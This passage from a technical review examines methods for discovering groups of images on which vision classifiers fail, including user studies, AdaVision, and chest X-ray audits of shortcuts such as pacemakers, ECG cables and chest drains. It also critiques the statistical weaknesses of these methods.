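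The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw the top 20 images of 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis per group. The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on its matching images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of the class.

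By this measure, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's groups and 35% from the baseline of random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. A kind of image on which the detector often fails is also common among its mistakes, which helps explain the baseline's 35%.

The percentages depend on how the researchers chose the images:

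| Matching images | Comparison images | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the hypothesis | Closest to the class name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the hypothesis | Whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the hypothesis than to the class name | Whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order is the same in every row, which makes it more credible than any single percentage. It is the opposite of the order on COCO's induced blindspots, where PlaneSpot did better than Domino. One reason may be that natural mistakes are less visible in the classifier's own features, which PlaneSpot uses. But the two methods differ in too many ways to tell whether this is the cause.

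The study has three weaknesses. A verdict based on 15 images is imprecise. If the detector is right on 60% of one kind of image and 80% of the class, the measured gap has a standard error of about 13 points. The images came from the same test set the methods had searched, so some may have been in the group itself, which would bias the verdict towards the hypothesis. Three people described each group, so the 136 verdicts are not independent and the differences are probably less certain than the p-values indicate.

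Participants found the methods' groups easier to describe than random mistakes. On average, a hypothesis fitted about 13 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot, compared with 9 of the 20 random mistakes. But only 60% of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 images were correct, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. The selection effect is a likely reason, since the methods can group similar-looking failures even when the detector usually recognises that kind of image.

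All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. It is therefore worth having two or three people describe each group separately and testing every distinct description. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counterexamples, such as correctly classified images that match their hypothesis. Such images would have immediately exposed the mistaken hypothesis about zebras with people.

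### When a program writes the description

Automatic descriptions need the same test. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues used Domino to group ImageNet validation images from six classes, such as bananas and brooms, and caption each group. They discarded 62% of the captions from one technique and 33% from another because they made no sense or did not mention the class. For each remaining caption, they took the first 50 matches from a search of five billion web images.

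Their own tool, AdaVision, has a person guide the search. The user types a description, marks which of the retrieved images the classifier gets wrong, and receives more images like those. A language model suggests further descriptions. The table shows how often ViT-H/14, a large classifier, and ResNet-50, a much smaller one, failed on new images.

| Description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
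| "A photo of" the class | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's captions, first technique | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino's captions, second technique | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

ViT-H/14 failed several times as often on images that fitted Domino's captions as on ordinary photographs of the same classes, so Gao and colleagues are a little harsh to conclude that these failure rates are close to baseline. But most of the gaps are below the ten points that Eyuboglu and colleagues require of a blindspot. One coherent caption described a woman on a chair holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of the new images that fitted it.

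Domino also had very few mistakes to group, because ViT-H/14 misclassified only about six of the 50 validation images in each class. A few mistakes can share a detail by chance, so an auditor of a very accurate classifier needs a much larger set of images or an active search like AdaVision's.

An active search brings back the selection effect because it is designed to find failures. Gao and colleagues avoided it by starting a new search from the description alone and leaving out images users had already seen. An auditor should do the same before reporting a failure rate.

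They also tested whether further training could repair confirmed weaknesses. Training ViT-H/14 on 600 images that matched AdaVision's descriptions raised its accuracy on held-out matching images from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training it on the same number of ordinary photographs of the six classes raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the gain did not depend on knowing the weaknesses. To check for new mistakes, they tested related images with other labels. For example, the classifier had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves, so they tested it on kitchens with real microwaves. Accuracy on these images did not fall.

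## Apply the methods to medical images

Chest X-rays look far more alike than web photographs do, and the detail that matters may be a thin tube or the direction of the X-ray beam. Metadata are often sparse. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age. Even with good metadata, dividing patients by several attributes at once leaves little data in each group, as Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*.

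### Drop the labels so that the method works after deployment

Once a hospital starts using a classifier, new X-rays arrive without confirmed diagnoses. Domino can't group these X-rays because it needs each image's label. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the label from Domino's likelihood, so the groups depend only on the classifier's predictions and the images' PCA-reduced CLIP vectors. They fitted 15 groups on validation images, then used the fitted model to assign separate test images to groups.

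The same model can assign a new patient's X-ray to a group, because it needs only the image and the classifier's prediction. The hospital can't measure accuracy on the new images without labels, but it can look up how accurate the classifier was on that group during testing. If the accuracy was low, a doctor can check the case. The hospital can also track whether groups with low accuracy are becoming more common.

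### Plant artefacts as a sanity check

The researchers first checked that the method could find groups they had created. They added two marks to chest X-rays: bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the bottom-left corner. The classifier had to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In the most biased version, each mark appeared in 80% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without. In the test set, each mark was equally common in both classes.

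With this design, an auditor who knows about only one mark sees only part of the problem. Each mark is four times as common with cardiomegaly as without it, so the two together multiply the odds of disease by 16. When only one mark is present, the two clues cancel out. Comparing images with and without lines mixes these cases.

The method found separate groups for all four combinations of marks, and the accuracies of the purer groups matched the true accuracies. An auditor who knew only about the lines would have missed much larger gaps in accuracy. However, the marks were bright and strongly correlated with the label, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the method finds subtle differences.

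### Compare the groups with age, sex and other metadata

Both studies then used CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich metadata. The table shows some of the 2026 results on 22,281 test images. Sensitivity is the share of cardiomegaly cases that the classifier detects.

| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
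| Men | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Patients over 60 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Patients with fluid in the lungs | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Discovered group A5: high predicted scores | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Discovered group A10: high scores, pacemakers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Discovered group A0: men with a high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

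Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups and from 0.80 to 0.95 across the metadata groups. Bissoto and colleagues compared each group with all the other images, using a two-sample test for accuracy and sensitivity, DeLong's test for the AUC, and a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. Accuracy differed significantly for 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 metadata groups. Only group A5 had a significantly different AUC.

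These results make the discovered groups look more informative than they are, because the method uses the classifier's predictions to form them. The classifier predicts cardiomegaly for nearly every image in A5, and about 61% of those images show it, so its accuracy there is 61%. The overall figures imply that about 15% of all the images show cardiomegaly. If so, splitting the test set by the classifier's prediction would give accuracies of about 58% for "yes" and 91% for "no". This gap is as large as the gap among the 15 discovered groups, and finding it requires no discovery method. Without A5, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 76% to 92%, about as widely as in the metadata groups.

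The same problem affects sensitivity. Suppose 100 men with a high body mass index have cardiomegaly, and the classifier detects 47 of them. If 42 of the detected cases go to A5 because of their high scores, the original group keeps 58 cases, of which the classifier detected five. Sensitivity in that group falls to 9%, although the classifier is no worse on these men than on anyone else. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients like those in A0 for manual assessment because the classifier detects so few of their cases. But its sensitivity for patients recorded as morbidly obese in the metadata is 0.47, the same as for all patients. Assigning the test images to groups by their CLIP vectors alone, as suggested earlier, would address this selection effect, which a Bonferroni correction doesn't.

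The 2025 study also tested the method on SLICE-3D, a set of skin lesion images. The method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was 5% accurate. At that accuracy, the classifier must have called nearly all the benign lesions malignant, so this may be another group defined mainly by the classifier's predictions. Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 50 for this dataset, which gives the predictions a lot of influence. They chose γ by raising it until the groups' purity, measured against known attributes, began to drop sharply.

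The discovered groups can still lead to useful findings. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in A10, so they retrained the classifier with a procedure designed to improve performance on the worst group, using only membership of A10 as the group label. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This result is promising but small in scale, since only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

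The classifier's accuracy on a group may also differ at another hospital. If only 40% of the images in A5 showed cardiomegaly instead of 61%, its accuracy on A5 would fall to about 40%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

### General CLIP, a medical encoder or the classifier's own features

BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on biomedical images and their texts. According to *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026), its text encoder is based on PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical text.

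Bissoto and colleagues' method found similar performance gaps with both encoders. With BiomedCLIP, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.94, and the worst group again consisted of images with high predicted scores. The predictions shape the worst group whichever encoder is used, so this comparison can't show much about which encoder is better at finding weaknesses.

The encoders differed more in what the images in each group had in common. Four of BiomedCLIP's 15 groups were associated with lung diseases such as pleural effusion, while none of CLIP's were. BiomedCLIP also produced a group of older patients, but no group linked to body mass index. Both encoders produced a group with pacemakers.

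Other tests suggest that medical training helps most when images have to be matched with text. In *MedicalNarratives* (2025), BiomedCLIP averaged 44.1 at retrieving matching images and texts, compared with 19.8 for CLIP. The gap was much smaller in *MedP-CLIP* (2026), which tested classification on four medical datasets without further training. BiomedCLIP classified 47.2% of images correctly, CLIP 44.2%, and MedCLIP, another medical encoder, 39.9%. A medical encoder is therefore the better choice if the auditor wants to describe groups in medical terms, but medical training doesn't guarantee better results than CLIP. Domino's original X-ray experiments, described earlier, gave stronger support for encoders trained on X-rays and reports.

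In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) instead searched the classifier's own features. To reduce the number of dimensions, they inserted a layer with 128 outputs before the final layer and trained only the new layer on the original task. Unlike PCA, this keeps information that helps with the diagnosis even if it varies little between images. They then fitted Gaussian clusters to the diseased and healthy images separately, choosing the number of clusters by BIC.

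They ranked the clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Small clusters can have extreme scores by chance, so they picked the worst cluster by the lower end of its confidence interval.

For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, this led them to a shortcut they had not known about. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters for the presence of ECG cables, which connect a patient to a heart monitor.

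| Images | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% with cables | 10% with cables |
| With atelectasis | 50% with cables | 99% with cables |

The classifier apparently treats cables as a sign of disease, so it does badly on healthy patients who have them and on diseased patients who don't.

The method also recovered the chest-drain shortcut, which helped explain why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women. In one dataset, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had drains, compared with 14.7% of women without it. When Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. An audit by sex alone would have found the gap but not this likely cause.

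### Add reports and metadata to the image

An X-ray often comes with a radiologist's report and a file header that records how it was taken. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) encoded the image, the report and the header with BiomedCLIP and joined the vectors. They then reduced the dimensionality of the joined vectors with PCA and grouped the images with Domino's full mixture model, including the labels.

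The researchers induced three kinds of blindspot in classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR, another large X-ray collection. The first was a shortcut based on tubes and other devices, the second was a shortage of side views with cardiomegaly, and the third was wrong labels on 30% of frontal views with a finding. Each test used 300 images, 60 of them in the blindspot, and they repeated it 100 times. The table gives the average precision-at-10 of the best group.

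| Input | Shortcut | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and report | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All mistakes, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

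Adding metadata to the image helped in all three tests, while adding the report clearly helped in only one. Using all three inputs was never best. The method gives each input equal weight, so an uninformative one can obscure important differences.

The 0.91 for metadata alone is less impressive than it looks because the file header records whether an X-ray is a side view, so an auditor could have found this blindspot by sorting the images by view. With wrong labels, metadata alone failed to produce a valid group in more than half of the runs. Inspecting the mistakes without grouping them did as well as searching the images.

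The reports also help name a group. Liu and colleagues gave each word a TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in one text but rare in the others. They then took each word's average score in the weak group and subtracted its average among correctly classified images of the same class. The words with the largest differences included "tube" and "line" for the shortcut and "lateral" for the side views. For the wrongly labelled frontal views, the top word was "portable", which makes sense if you know that portable machines usually take frontal X-rays.

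A radiologist writes the report after looking at the image, so this version suits audits of past cases but can't warn a doctor about an X-ray that nobody has read yet.

### Search the frequencies of an X-ray

Halimi and colleagues represent the images without a neural network, because a classifier's features may not record differences in sharpness or noise that cause mistakes.

They apply a Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe edges and grain. For each frequency r, they average the strength of the waves over all directions to get P(r). This reduces the image to a single curve. The distance between two images is

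1 − corr(Pᵢ, Pⱼ),

where corr is the correlation between their curves. Multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change the correlation, so two X-rays that differ only in overall signal strength have a distance of zero.

The membership rule is hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds the median distance between images. It then puts all clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

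The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on three collections from other hospitals. In one collection, the AUC for pleural effusion was 0.645 on the worst cluster and at least 0.824 on every group defined by age, sex or view. They don't give a confidence interval for the 0.645. An AUC computed from ten diseased and ten healthy images would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the worst of several small clusters could score that low partly by chance.

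A separate test with k-medoids, a relative of k-means, is more convincing. For three kinds of classifier, the AUC varied more between frequency clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes almost twice as much. The outliers were also harder to classify in seven of nine tests, and the AUC dropped by about 0.09 on average across all nine.

The frequency curve may therefore expose faults that come from the scanner or image processing. But Halimi and colleagues report that visible or demographic differences don't readily explain the clusters. If nobody can say what the images in a cluster share, the cluster doesn't meet this report's definition of a blindspot, although a hospital could still use it to flag unreliable cases.

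### Tie the groups to attributes that have names

CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, instead allows only groups that a clinician can name. It represents each image by its predicted attributes, such as the patient's age range or the image quality, which leaves only a handful of dimensions. Each group contains the images that share a value of one attribute.

A separate model predicts each attribute, and CAPRA corrects its probabilities using a small set of images with true metadata. If s is the model's vector of scores, the corrected probability of value v is

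q(v) = (1 − λ) softmax(s / τ)(v) + λ C(v̂, v).

Here τ softens overconfident scores, v̂ is the most likely value, and C(v̂, v) is how often images predicted to be v̂ have the true value v. Suppose the model gives "poor quality" a probability of 0.9, but only 60% of the images it labels poor are actually poor. With λ = 0.5, the corrected probability is 0.75. CAPRA gives more weight to attributes that it predicts reliably and on which the classifier's performance varies most.

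The table shows how often the groups matched the true values of the attribute most closely tied to failure. The image-only method forms groups without named attributes, and ExMap clusters heatmaps of the regions that influence the classifier.

| Images | Image-only | ExMap | CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Skin lesions | 29% | 28% | 82% |
| Chest X-rays | 72% | 84% | 71% |

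CAPRA was much better than the image-only groups on two datasets but slightly worse on X-rays. On all of them, it had the advantage of learning the attributes from true metadata. On the retinal images, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the data had metadata.

The paper also gives a reason to distrust large performance gaps, which are useful only if the groups correspond to real kinds of patients or images. On the X-rays, accuracy differed by 6 points between groups defined by the true metadata, 23 between CAPRA's groups and 81 between the image-only groups. *Beyond Metadata* treats a smaller gap as better in this comparison, whereas Bissoto and colleagues treat a larger one as a success.

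Like other methods with a fixed vocabulary, CAPRA would miss a weakness related to pacemakers if nobody had recorded the pacemakers, whereas Bissoto and colleagues noticed them by looking through a group of images.

### Choices in the five approaches

| Study | Representation | Reduction | Membership rule | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues | CLIP or BiomedCLIP | PCA | Gaussian clusters with predictions but no labels | Chest X-rays, skin lesions |
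| Olesen and colleagues | Classifier's own features | Trained layer with 128 outputs | Gaussian clusters within each class | Chest X-rays |
| Liu and colleagues | BiomedCLIP vectors of images, reports and metadata | PCA | Gaussian clusters with labels and predictions | Chest X-rays |
| Halimi and colleagues | Strength of each frequency | Average over directions | Hierarchical clusters | Chest X-rays |
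| *Beyond Metadata* | Predicted attributes | A few named attributes | Value of one attribute | Retinas, skin lesions, chest X-rays |

### Can a doctor understand the groups?

*Beyond Metadata* objects that groups found in a learned representation may be "clinically opaque". A doctor may learn that the classifier does badly on group 6, but not what went wrong or which patients are affected.

Bissoto and colleagues respond by comparing each group with the available metadata. For an attribute such as sex, they use Cohen's h,

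h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ is the attribute's share inside the group and p₂ its share outside. They report an attribute only if the difference is statistically significant and h is at least 0.3 in either direction. About 59% of the test images show men, so a group would have to be roughly 73% male to qualify. The view and the direction of the beam were the most distinctive attributes, while sex and other demographic attributes mattered less. Even with these rich metadata, seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown".

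They argue that a hospital can still act on an unexplained group by sending the patients in it to a specialist or keeping their images as a hard test for later versions of the classifier. These are reasonable precautions, but they don't tell a developer what to fix.

Another option is to use radiology reports. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) retrieves sentences from these reports and uses a language model to turn them into hypotheses, such as that the classifier relies on chest tubes. It found this shortcut with each of four medical encoders, and real reports worked better than ones written by a model.

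Even when a blindspot has a clear name, the accuracy measured on it may be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of about 31% on pneumothorax images that their method classified as having no tube, but they report 60.3% for the ordinary classifier on patients without tubes. Their method uses the classifier's own features to detect tubes, so it may select the cases that the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

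For an unexplained group, the next step is to show a radiologist a sample of its images beside correctly classified ones from outside the group. Olesen and colleagues found the ECG cables by comparing the best and worst clusters this way. They warn that other features may be invisible, so the scanner settings and the frequency curve are worth checking too.
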